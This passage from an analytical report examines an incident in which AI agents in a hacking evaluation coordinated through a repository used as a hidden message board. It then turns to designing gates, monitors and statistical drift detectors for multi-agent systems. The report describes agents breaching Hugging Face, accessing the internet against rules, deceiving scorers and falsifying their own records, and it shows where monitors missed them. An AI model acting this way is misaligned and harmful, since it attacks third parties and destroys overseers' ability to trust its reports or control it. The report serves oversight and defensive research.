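| Around 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI has reported no decision | Number of agents writing to the repository, which should have been close to zero |
| 27 June | A security tool detected network scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the repository as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop | Number of participants and messages per hour, to show whether one agent or many were involved |
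| 4–7 July | The repository failed under heavy agent traffic. After an alert on 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the repository offline, paused a number of evaluations and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July | Messages per hour in the days before the failure |
| 8–10 July | OpenAI has reported no alert | The evaluation continued | Number of participants, which passed 50 within three hours of the main board's first message |
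| 11 July | OpenAI has reported no alert | The evaluation continued | Convergence on one topic, as the share of the board's agents working on the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% |
| 13–17 July | Hugging Face locked the agents out, and on 16 July it disclosed an intrusion | On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data | Number of agents discussing Hugging Face, which could have linked the intrusion to the test |
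| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity involving internal accounts. Responders linked it to ExploitGym | OpenAI began stopping the active runs about five and a half hours after the alert | Number of participants, to show how many runs to stop |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely and told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible | None needed, because the alarm had already sounded |

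The alert on 27 June is the most instructive. The tool worked, and the responders who followed it up correctly identified the message board. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have done so because scanning a network is normal in a test of hacking skill, so the alert could have looked like an agent doing its job. A count of the agents using the board would have been harder to explain as normal, because no version of the task called for agents in separate runs to talk to one another.

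What the responders had learned did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response. According to OpenAI, when the repository failed a week later, those leaders did not know about the board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. Staff treated the failure as a break-in to one piece of software. They fixed the weakness and rebuilt the repository, but agents had a new board running soon after the tests resumed.

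The first note from one agent to others dates from 12 May. The first automatic alert that OpenAI reports came 46 days later, and OpenAI took another 22 days to begin shutting down ExploitGym, so about a third of the total delay came after that alert. OpenAI's own chronology shows that several people had seen parts of what the agents were doing, though no one had realised the whole of it. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the agents as hacking for two months without anyone realising what they were doing, which is true only of the whole picture.

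### Which group measures would have worked

The number of participants looks like the best early measure. Traffic on the main board fell from about 400 messages an hour in the first three hours to about 255 in the next three, so an alarm for rising traffic would not have gone off between those periods. Meanwhile, the number of agents rose from 53 to 76. Both figures would have stood out against a baseline of zero, and both were available about 50 hours before the first data left Hugging Face.

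A supervisor needs to judge message volume against each group's baseline. Over the five days to 13 July, the board averaged nearly 600 messages and files an hour. OpenAI's mathematics agents, which were allowed to communicate, sent about 50 times as many, so a fixed limit that suited one group would be useless for the other. For agents that are supposed to be isolated, a supervisor can use a much simpler rule and investigate any sustained exchange between separate runs.

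Staff could count messages only if they knew the channel existed, as some did from 27 June. Before then, OpenAI could still have looked for unusual use of the repository. By 20 July, the part that held the main board contained about 20 million entries, and METR's first inspection suggested that fewer than 5% came from ordinary use. A weekly comparison with normal downloads would probably have revealed the problem, even if nobody had read the messages.

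Convergence on one topic would have given a later warning. The share of agents working on the Hugging Face attack began to climb rapidly at about 06:00 on 11 July, after the first data had left the company's servers but about ten hours before agents first ran commands there. A broader measure could have given a warning sooner, since by 10 July most messages were already about ways to trick the scorer. But a supervisor would have needed a program that could sort terse, heavily abbreviated messages by subject.

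OpenAI's review of one training run found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. An alarm based only on the number of messages would have missed this drift. Detecting it would have required a person or program to judge what the messages contained.

### Would OpenAI's current monitoring have caught it?

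OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system uses AI models to read agents' written reasoning (their chain of thought) and their actions. OpenAI already had such monitoring in July, but applied it mainly to its staff's use of coding agents and much less to research runs like this one.

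The timing is plausible, because a page sent by the early hours of 10 July would have met the claim, and the main board had existed for more than a day by then. A program that read the agents' reasoning would also have had plenty to find, because that reasoning was unusually open. The agents wrote plainly about cheating and deceiving the scorer, and METR found that they showed little interest in disguising their thoughts, even while they worked on falsifying records of their actions.

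Still, the claim is the company's own reconstruction. OpenAI has not published which activity would have triggered the page, or how many false alarms the same settings would have produced across its other tests. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight helped it improve its detection of this type of behaviour, and a monitor adjusted after an incident can be expected to detect that incident. A better test would run the monitor on a large set of hacking tests, some in which agents stayed within bounds and some with violations that its designers had not seen.

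METR's experience gives some reason for doubt. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, and its first search for deception missed the falsified records. In another case, the model's summary of an agent's disguised attempt to alter Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the attempt was malicious. OpenAI's monitor may be better at this, but nobody outside the company has published a test of it.

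The two reports also disagree about how far the falsification went. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. METR found falsified results in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. Both can be true if the monitors read a different record from those transcripts, but neither report explains the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters because a monitor that relies on agents' recorded actions needs a record the agents cannot alter.

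A timely page might not have prevented the attack, because staff would still have had to act on it. On 27 June an alert reached staff, who understood part of what was happening and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause activity unless they can quickly show that the alert is a false alarm, so the same alert might now lead them to pause the run.

OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The technical report specifies that the models lacked the filters, standing instructions and automatic review that accompany OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that adding the software and instructions from its coding product cut the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task by more than 99%. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged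 most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

These results are relevant to customers, but the incident took place where the protections were off, because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well a model can hack. OpenAI could still have left on a monitor that only watches and reports, since it would not have changed the scores. A separate gate for the whole group could have stopped the test once agents in different runs began to cooperate.

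### How independent the investigation was

METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms of the investigation on 29 July. It covered events from 26 June to 13 July and seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry worked. The researchers spent six days on site over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from cases marked in the text.

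The Indian Express criticises this arrangement, saying that OpenAI dictated the terms, let the researchers in for only a few days and limited them to the week of the attack. The agreed period was in fact two and a half weeks, but nearly all the transcripts METR read date from 7 July or later, so the newspaper's description is close to what happened. As a result, METR could not examine most of the warnings in the table. The available information about the decisions in late May and on 27 June comes from OpenAI, which made them.

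METR also got less access than it had called for. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In this case, METR could not run the main model, and training was out of scope.

By METR's account, the cooperation was better than these terms suggest. OpenAI staff answered questions during a busy period, and the company twice invited the researchers back when they raised concerns about missing data. After the first visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts. A later check by OpenAI suggested that these held only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit they received nearly 1,200 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, and only then discovered that agents had falsified some of their records. If the investigation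 had ended after the two days originally planned, the published account would have left out the falsification.

METR also says it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. But more time on site would not remove this pressure, because an investigator that needs a company's permission for its next investigation has a reason to be careful in the current one, whatever its intentions.

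The counts of agents and messages are probably close to the truth. The number of messages comes from a copy of the board itself. To check whether its transcripts were complete, METR had 100 randomly chosen messages traced. Of these, 93 led to the exact action that produced them, and six more led to a likely author among the transcripts. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on an AI model's classification of each transcript.

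The accounts of what agents were trying to do are less certain. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the analysis. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous", because the model was often swayed by the agents' reasoning. METR suspects that this made the agents look better intentioned and better coordinated than they were. It noticed no deliberate deception by the model but says it cannot rule it out.

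Falsified records add to the uncertainty. METR found them in at least 96 of the transcripts it examined, or about 7%. All were small tests and easy to spot, but METR's search missed at least one known case, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. More skilful falsification would also have been harder to find.

Researchers may not learn for some time how much the board itself contributed to the break-in attempts, which matters for supervision. To find out, they would have to run the same model on the same impossible tasks, without any way for the agents to communicate, and count how many tried to break into other systems. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model, and even the company's own researchers could not use it when METR was on site.

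## Choosing what the gate checks and where it stands

OpenAI's agents coordinated through a software repository that nobody had intended as a channel, so a gate on official messages would have missed this coordination. A gate's designer has to decide which actions must pass through it, what to compare those actions with, and whether to judge a single action, one agent's sequence of actions, or the combined actions of the whole group.

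### Which actions must pass the gate

Checking every step of every agent's reasoning would be slow, and most steps can't hurt anyone. Li and colleagues would reserve strong checks for actions that could break a safety rule and use lighter checks for the rest. Strong checks would cover sending information outside the organisation, delegating work, deleting files, changing the settings of live systems, running operating-system commands, writing to memory, using sensitive tools and doing anything irreversible.

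Delegation and memory are easy to leave out of a gate's checks because they happen inside the group. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much private information passes through them. It ran 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work on five language models, with a coordinating agent that handed tasks to workers. In the 4,979 valid runs, private information leaked into 27.2% of final answers, 46.7% of shared memories and 68.8% of messages between agents. When a single agent did the work, 43.2% of final answers leaked, so a company that read only final answers would conclude that switching to a group had improved privacy. In one healthcare workflow, the appointment confirmation contained no private information, but the scheduling agent had sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent.

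The researchers count any transfer of private information that the task did not require as a leak, even to another agent in the same company, so many of these leaks may not have harmed anyone. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old. But the result shows why a check on the final answer comes too late for this type of rule, since the information has already moved by then. The gate has to stand where agents send messages and write to memory.

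### What the gate compares an action with

The simplest rule is a fixed limit, such as $5,000 per order. Other rules depend on facts that change, such as the remaining budget or whether a supplier is still approved. A gate can also compare behaviour with a baseline, which requires statistics about the group.

Whatever rule the gate applies, it needs the fact that decides the case. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves that a decision-maker can always choose a valid action only if the situations that look the same to it share at least one valid action. If *k* situations look the same and no action is valid in more than one of them, even the best strategy can guarantee success only 1/*k* of the time. In one of Heng's tests, a language model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the deciding event. Without that event it solved 12 to 17, about what guessing would achieve, even with more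 reasoning, reviewer roles or majority votes. Adding one sentence stating the missing fact brought the score back to 40.

Suppose the legal department suspended a supplier this morning, but the gate's list dates from yesterday. The gate has no information about the suspension, so even a more capable model could not detect it when checking an order to that supplier. But the gate can hold the order until someone confirms the supplier's status. Holding is acceptable whether or not the supplier has been suspended, which is a good reason to hold actions that the gate lacks the information to judge.

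### One action, one agent's sequence or the group's total

Checking actions one at a time is enough when the harm is visible in a single action, as with an order for $50,000. It is less reliable for long-running agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that got around a security control during limited internal use. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

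OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay. Another reviewer might have rated one of the misses, a failed attempt to get into other employees' computing environments, as more serious.

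OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it found that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. A monitor that follows one session can detect an agent that breaks a rule in small steps, but it is less suited to detecting hundreds of agents that each do part of the work.

Some rules apply only to the group's total. Suppose each of the fifty purchasing agents may open 100 customer records a day, and the company wants the group to open no more than 1,000. The agents can open 5,000 without any of them exceeding its own limit. Reading every agent's full trajectory wouldn't reveal this unless someone added up the records opened, so the gate needs one counter for the whole group.

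Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested a rule of this type in one of five simulated company workflows. Five service agents could each pay a customer up to $20 in compensation, but company policy capped the total at $40 per quarter. In 47 of 60 runs, payments that were each within the $20 limit together exceeded the cap. In 33 of the 48 runs that exceeded the cap for any reason, the agent whose payment did so already had the earlier total. In one run, the billing agent paid $10 after reading that the customer had already received $40, and the next agent paid $15 after reading that the total was $50.

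The researchers then moved the check to the point of payment, where software refused any amount that would take the customer's total over the cap. None of 20 new runs exceeded the cap. The retest used only one model, which had broken the cap in two of its six earlier runs, but a check that refuses the payment doesn't depend on the model's restraint. Heng found the same pattern in three-agent teams with a shared allowance of 20 commands. All five teams overspent, and four out of five still did when they could see the live count. None did when the software around the agents kept the count and refused the twenty-first command. *Agent Contracts* (2026) distinguishes soft enforcement, which tells the agent its limit and relies on its cooperation, from hard enforcement, which intercepts the action.

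A shared counter can still fail if agents check it at the same moment. Suppose it stands at 950, with a limit of 1,000, and three agents each request 50 records. All three read 950, conclude that their requests fit within the limit, and proceed, bringing the total to 1,100. Combining the check and the reservation into a single step prevents this, because the first request takes the last 50 and the other two fail. *Token Budgets* (2026) compares the two designs and treats reserving before the action, then returning anything unused, as the correct practice.

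The company could also avoid a shared counter by giving each agent a fixed quota of 20 records. The total could then never exceed 1,000, but an agent that needed 60 for one case could not get them, even if the other 49 were idle. Supervisors could divide quotas further. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that a group stays within its overall budget if, at every level, an agent's own spending plus the budgets it hands out never exceeds what it received. A supervisor that received 200 records and used 50 could hand out at most 150. Software can check a plan against this rule before any agent starts work.

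### How a rule weakens before it reaches the action

Counters work for rules about amounts, but many safety rules are written as sentences, which are open to constraint drift. Li and colleagues distinguish five modes of drift by where the rule weakens.

| Mode | Where the rule weakens | Example from a coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drift | Summaries and stored notes | A ban on deleting files outside one folder becomes advice to tidy up irrelevant files |
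| Authority drift | Delegation | Permission to read a file becomes permission to change the settings of a live system |
| Information-flow drift | Messages and tool inputs | An agent puts a secret access key in a message to another agent |
| Accountability drift | Logs | An agent deletes a file, and the log doesn't show who authorised it |
| Utility-induced drift | Learning and optimisation | An agent deletes a failing test and reports success |

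The modes overlap. For example, a summary that omits a confidentiality rule can lead the next agent to disclose a secret. Distinguishing the modes still helps in choosing a repair, because better summaries won't fix a delegated permission that was too broad.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured memory drift. When an agent's working text grows too long, the software around it summarises or drops the older parts. Chen found that this removed rules that agents had reliably obeyed while the rules were visible. The effect was 8.3 times larger for a company's own policies than for hard safety norms. A likely reason is that models learn general norms in training, while a company's policies exist only in the working text. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained its long-running model to remember them better.

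Chen pinned the rule so that the summary could not remove it. This reduced violations to zero and took up only about 47 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Chen also reports cases in which pinning fails. An agent may also break a rule it can see, as the compensation agents did.

### Checking a request step by step

Li and colleagues propose keeping the rules outside the agents. Their design, Constraint State Governance, makes each rule a signed record with a version number, an expiry date, a description of where it applies and a test that software can run. The gate stores these records along with each agent's permissions, the remaining budgets and labels on sensitive data.

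An agent that wants to take a critical action sends the gate a request. The request names the action, the permission the agent is relying on, its supporting evidence and the version of the gate's records that it is working from. Software works out what the action would read, write, delete or disclose, and the gate then goes through these steps:

1. **Current rules.** The agent must be working from the latest version of the records. An agent that relies on an old summary fails here.
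2. **Delegated authority.** The permission must be valid and must belong to this agent.
3. **Scope.** The action's effects must fall within that permission.
4. **Information flow.** The labels and budgets must allow the data to go where the action would send it.
5. **Rule tests.** The action must pass the test attached to every active rule.
6. **Evidence.** The agent must have supplied the evidence that the rules require.
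7. **Log entry.** The gate carries out the action if it passed every check and otherwise blocks it. Either way, it records the decision and the reason.

Each new log entry updates a digital fingerprint calculated from all the entries so far. If someone later alters an old entry, the fingerprint no longer matches.

Suppose a user asks a group of coding agents to fix a login bug. The user forbids them to expose access keys, send code outside the company, change live settings, delete tests or run destructive commands without evidence. The patching agent, which may write only in the authentication folder, asks to change the login file there and attaches the result of a failing login test. Its records are current and its permission is valid. The file is in the permitted folder, no data leaves the company, and the change breaks none of the user's rules. The failing test shows why the change is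 needed, so the gate applies the change and logs the decision.

Later, a cleanup agent asks to delete the file that contains the login test. Its records may be current and its permission genuine, and deleting the file sends no data anywhere. But Li and colleagues allow this agent to remove only temporary files, so the request should fail the scope check. It also fails the check for the rule against deleting tests. The file stays and the log records the attempt, whether or not the agent remembered the rule.

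As published, the procedure checks the remaining budgets but doesn't reduce them after an action, so several agents could spend the same remaining amount. To enforce a group total, a company would have to add at least the reservation step.

### What the guarantee depends on

Li and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, any critical action taken must have passed every check under the rules then in force. They assume that nobody can forge the signatures or defeat the fingerprints, which is standard in cryptography. They also assume that every critical action goes through the gate, and that each rule's test gives the right answer from the description of the action's effects. These last two assumptions are much harder to satisfy.

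The Hugging Face incident shows how the assumption about coverage can fail. A designer listing the critical actions in advance might well have left out writing to a software repository because it would have seemed routine, and the procedure offers no protection against actions that never reach it.

A wrong description of the effects is just as serious. If an agent asks to run a cleanup script, the effects depend on the script's contents, and software that checks only the command could miss a deletion. Li and colleagues recommend that when an action's effects are uncertain, the gate should have the request repaired, run the action in isolation or escalate it, rather than silently approve it. They acknowledge that labels may be incomplete and that attackers may compromise tools. An instruction such as "be careful with this data" may also never become a test that software can run, they add,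 in which case people still have to interpret it.

To see how much such checks could catch, Li and colleagues replayed the 4,979 AgentLeak runs through a reduced version of the design that covers only information flow and logging. Filtering only the final answers cut leaks in those answers from 27.2% to 2.9%, but 68.8% of runs still leaked somewhere, almost the same as before. Checking messages and memory as well cut leaks to 3.3% in messages, 2.7% in memory and 5.7% of runs overall.

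This is good evidence about where to put the check, but weaker evidence of how well the full design would work. The runs had already finished, so no agent had to continue with a censored message. In a live system, the recipient might ask again, guess the missing detail or fail at its task. The benchmark also specifies which information is sensitive and which the task requires, whereas a company would have to work this out. The replay did not test delegated authority.

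The details of the policy also matter. In a further test on held-out runs, the strictest policy exposed no forbidden information but also removed all the permitted information from the final answers. A policy that treated each type of information separately kept all the permitted information, with forbidden exposure of 1.7%.

### Where checks catch errors

Ma and colleagues studied where in a workflow errors arise and where agents catch them. In another of their simulations, a finance manager says he personally leans towards giving a customer an 18% discount. Only a pricing committee can approve the discount, and nobody has asked the committee. Agents then pass this information through a summary, a customer database, a sales forecast and a draft email. A sales representative decides whether to send, edit or hold the email.

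Signs of drift appeared in 96 of 150 runs across ten models, usually because a personal opinion had started to look like a decision. The agents caught 60 of these before they reached the customer, 35 of them at the sales representative's checkpoint. In 38 runs, the customer received an email that misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

The sales representative and all the other participants were language models, so the 35 catches don't show how well a human would do the job. A human might know the customer's history, or might approve emails without reading them after a long day. The sales representative was also the only participant that could hold the email, which may explain its success more than better judgement does.

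The errors often began much earlier than the final checkpoint. The first summary dropped the manager's hedging in 137 of the 146 cases that the researchers could assess. The database added to the problem because its status field had only four values, none of which could express a personal opinion that the committee had not considered. In 41 runs, the discount's decision status first went wrong in the database. Improving only the final checkpoint would leave the source of these errors in place.

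The researchers also removed the time pressure by moving the deadline from 18 days away to 120 and taking the urgency out of the original conversation. Misleading emails fell from 9 in 30 runs to 5. But emails held back rose from 9 to 17, so the share of sent emails that were misleading fell only slightly, from 9 of 21 (43%) to 5 of 13 (38%). Most of the improvement came from sending fewer emails, which may have been right, since nobody had approved the discount. Telling agents to prefer the less definite version when two records disagreed also cut misleading emails to 5, but agents still sent 21 emails. With only 30 runs in each condition, some of these differences could be due to chance.

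Time pressure had a much larger effect in another workflow, where an agent had to choose a reviewer for a contract. The agent bypassed the only reviewer with access to company policy in 23 of 30 runs with a tight deadline, and in 6 without one.

A late checkpoint is little use if it lacks the relevant facts. In a third workflow, an assistant asked a specialist for information on behalf of an employee. The specialist gave the assistant restricted details in 73 of 90 runs, and the assistant passed them on in 70. The assistant was the last check before the employee, but the handoff did not include a record of what the employee was allowed to see. After the researchers changed the software to attach that record to each handoff, no restricted details reached the employee in 20 new runs.

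Simulations like these help researchers compare designs, because they can run the same workflow many times and change one condition, but they can't show how often such failures occur in real companies. Ma and colleagues built each workflow so that a particular failure could happen, and a language model judged whether the emails were misleading. The repairs also had little testing. After the researchers strengthened the sales representative's check, 3 of 20 emails still misstated the discount's status. The confidence interval for that result, 5% to 36%, includes the original rate of 25%.

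### One gate as a bottleneck and a single point of failure

A gate that every critical action must pass could slow the whole group down. If it breaks, the group either stops or carries on unchecked, and if an attacker takes control of it, every agent is exposed.

Speed is the easier problem. Anthropic's monitor made more than a billion decisions in August, or over 370 a second on average, so central checking is possible at that scale for a company with enough computing power. Counters need even less computing power. In the design in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), the work of finding the right counter grows with the logarithm of the number of counters, so doubling the number adds only about one step. A company could run these simple tests on every critical action, ask a language model to judge only the unclear cases, and send the hardest to a person, so that most actions avoid the slow checks.

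The procedure from Li and colleagues could create its own bottleneck. Each agent must match a version that includes the log's fingerprint, which changes with every decision. Taken literally, the procedure would make the other 49 agents' requests out of date after every decision on one agent's request. A company could avoid this by requiring agents to match only the current version of the rules and permissions, and having the gate look up the budgets itself.

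Another option is to give each agent its own enforcer. *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) does this with enforcers that need no information about the whole group, and proves that they can guarantee safety wherever a certain type of central gate could. But the proof relies on a precise mathematical model of what the agents can do, and nobody has such a model for agents that write and run their own code. In the worst case, the time needed to compute each agent's enforcer also grows with the square of the group's size, so going from 50 agents to 10,000 could multiply it by 40,000.

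The usual way to handle a broken gate is to make it fail closed, so that it blocks an action whenever a check fails or can't run. The task can sometimes continue anyway. In one run with the repaired handoff, the software rejected three requests that lacked the required record of permissions, and the assistant then answered the employee's question from public information. But failing closed can also block legitimate work. In the researchers' fourth workflow, about the cause of a service outage, an early version of the gate blocked well-supported reports until the researchers redesigned it. If the purchasing company's gate were down for an hour, its agents couldn't place orders during that time. Staff under pressure might then open a way around the gate, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The company could reduce that temptation by letting agents place small orders from fixed quotas while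 the gate was down.

Failing closed doesn't help if the gate is working but approves something it should have blocked. Catching that error takes a second check that is unlikely to make the same mistake. In the outage workflow, a senior manager wrongly blamed an outside supplier, and the official report repeated the claim in 24 of 120 runs. Ma and colleagues added a checker that examined the evidence without seeing the manager's claim, and the false claim appeared in none of 20 new runs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the retest used only GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played the manager in the original test but had not been tested as a reviewer. The two OpenAI models that had been tested as reviewers never repeated the claim, even without the checker.

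A second check also needs its own source of information. If it reads only the gate's log, it will miss any action that the log leaves out. The purchasing company could have a separate program compare suppliers' invoices with the gate's log every night. An invoice with no matching entry would reveal an order that never passed the gate.

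## Measuring drift in groups of language-model agents

By comparing invoices with the gate's log, the purchasing company could find orders that never went through the gate, but not a gradual change in the orders that did. To detect such a change, it has to compare its agents' current behaviour with their past behaviour. It chooses which features of their behaviour to track, records a baseline and picks a way to measure distance from it. It then tests whether the distance is larger than chance would produce, and looks for the agents responsible.

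### Turning behaviour into numbers

Some behaviour is already numerical, such as the value of an order or the number of messages an agent sends. Choices are easy to turn into numbers, such as the share of orders that goes to each supplier. Free text is harder to measure because two agents can give the same advice in different words.

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, usually several hundred of them. The model that produces the lists gives similar ones to texts with similar meanings. Each list is a point in space, so software can measure the straight-line distance between two texts or the angle between them. The usual measure of the angle between lists *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

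cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

The texts the company compares can matter more than the embedding model it uses. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a drift detector for coding agents that compares each user prompt with a small set of reference texts about good and bad behaviour. Successive changes to the design raised its accuracy from 0.51 to 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper identifies the choice of reference texts as the main factor.

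The features also determine which drift the company can detect. If it tracks only spending, it won't notice that forty agents have begun to use the same supplier. Tracking more features reduces this risk, but each adds a source of false alarms.

### Recording a baseline

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the baseline has to record normal variation as well as the average. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. If 5% of an agent's answers change, that could be a real change if the normal rate is 2.8%, but ordinary noise if it is 7.0%. The paper reviews several studies of drift in deployed models and finds that none reports how small a change its method could detect.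 The company can estimate this limit by measuring the unchanged group twice and seeing how far the results differ.

The baseline should also record the agents' model versions, prompts and tools. The same paper cites two tests of ChatGPT-5, two months apart, between which the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. The provider can point that model name at updated versions. According to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), guarantees about error rates may also need to be worked out again after such a change.

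Updating the baseline automatically can hide slow drift. Suppose a group's behaviour moves by 0.05 standard deviations a day, where the standard deviation measures how widely the values normally vary, and the company compares each day with the average of the previous seven. On a steady trend, that average equals the group's position four days earlier, because (1 + 2 + … + 7)/7 = 4, so the gap is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 standard deviations. After 60 days the group has moved by 3 standard deviations, but the gap is still 0.2.

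A fixed baseline would show the whole movement. The moving average still helps detect sudden jumps, so the company could keep both and require a person to approve any change to the fixed baseline.

How often the company measures drift also matters. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) tracked how far simulated groups moved towards the views of extremist members. In an epidemic scenario, more than 96% of the final drift appeared in the first round, while in a financial crisis scenario it grew steadily over all five rounds. In an election scenario, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved almost as far as the others in the first round, then largely returned to their earlier views. Comparing only the start and end would have missed most of that movement, and agents that can place orders might have acted on it in the meantime.

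### How a group can move when no member stands out

Suppose a larger company has 100 purchasing agents. Each agent's daily score varies around its own baseline with a standard deviation of 1, and all the scores then shift upwards by 0.3. If the company investigates any agent that scores more than 3 standard deviations above its baseline, the shift is very hard to notice. An unchanged agent crosses that line on about 0.13% of days and a shifted one on about 0.35%, so the company would investigate an agent about every three days instead of about once a week.

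The group's average is much more sensitive because individual variation largely cancels out. If the agents vary independently, the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the average, is

SE = σ/√*n* = 1/√100 = 0.1

The shift of 0.3 is therefore 3 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.

But agents that read the same file or run on the same model rarely vary independently. If the scores of every pair of agents have a correlation of ρ, the standard error becomes

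SE = σ√((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*)

With ρ at only 0.1, the standard error is 0.33, so the same shift is about 0.9 standard errors, well within ordinary variation. As with the correlated forecasters, adding agents hardly helps. These 100 agents provide only about as much information as nine independent ones.

If the company wrongly assumed independence, it would put its alarm lines 0.3 above and below the baseline, and the group's average would cross one of them on more than a third of ordinary days. Estimating the standard error from how much the group's average varied in the past is safer. Measuring for longer can also help. If the agents' shared influences differ from day to day, averaging over 11 days makes a distance of 0.3 equal to 3 standard errors again, instead of 0.9.

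### Control charts and the cumulative-sum test

A control chart plots a measurement over time, with a centre line at the baseline average μ₀ and limits usually set at μ₀ ± 3*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the plotted value. A point outside the limits raises an alarm. In the company with fifty agents, the $215,000 alarm is the upper limit of such a chart if normal daily spending averages $200,000 with a standard deviation of $5,000.

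This type of chart evaluates each day separately, so it detects large jumps quickly but small lasting changes slowly. If spending rose to $205,000 and stayed there, it would have only a 2.3% chance of crossing the upper limit each day, so the alarm would take 44 days on average.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations instead. It first expresses each day's value *x* as a number of standard deviations from the baseline, *z* = (*x* − μ₀)/*s*. It then updates a running total *C*, which starts at zero:

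*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

The alarm goes off when *C* exceeds a threshold *h*. The test subtracts an allowance *k* every day so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. *C* never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset a later rise. Users commonly set *k* to half the shift they want to detect. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, a lasting rise to $205,000 adds about 0.5 a day to *C* and sets off the alarm after ten or eleven days, compared with 44 days for the chart.

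The table applies the same settings to the purchasing agents whose average order grows by 1% each working day, leaving out random variation.

| Working day | Daily spending | *z* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $202,000 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | $204,020 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 3 | $206,060 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| 4 | $208,121 | 1.62 | 2.14 |
| 5 | $210,202 | 2.04 | 3.68 |
| 6 | $212,304 | 2.46 | 5.64 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off on the sixth day, two days earlier than the fixed threshold. CUSUM would also detect the change that the fixed threshold missed, in which spending settled at $212,500. That level is 2.5 standard deviations above the baseline, so it adds 2 to the total each day and raises the alarm on the third day.

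The last time the total was zero is an estimate of when the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this method to locate where an attack starts within a prompt. In the table, the total was last zero on day 1, so the company could first examine the messages and software updates from around that day.

This version of the test detects only increases, so the company would need a second total, using −*z*, to detect decreases. Both totals assume that deviations on ordinary days are independent from one day to the next. If a busy Monday usually leads to a busy Tuesday, the total will build up too easily. The company can correct for regular patterns first, or set *h* by running the test on past periods when nothing had changed.

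### Finding the members that changed

After an alarm about the group, the company can compare each agent with its own baseline. A permutation test does this without assuming that the data follow any particular distribution. Suppose the company has 25 of an agent's answers from before the alarm and 25 from after it. If the agent hasn't changed, the labels "before" and "after" are interchangeable. Software shuffles the labels *B* times and measures the distance between the two sets after each shuffle. The p-value, the probability of a distance at least as large as the real one if nothing had changed, is

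*p* = (1 + number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one)/(1 + *B*)

If 9 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the real distance, *p* is 10/1,000, or 0.01.

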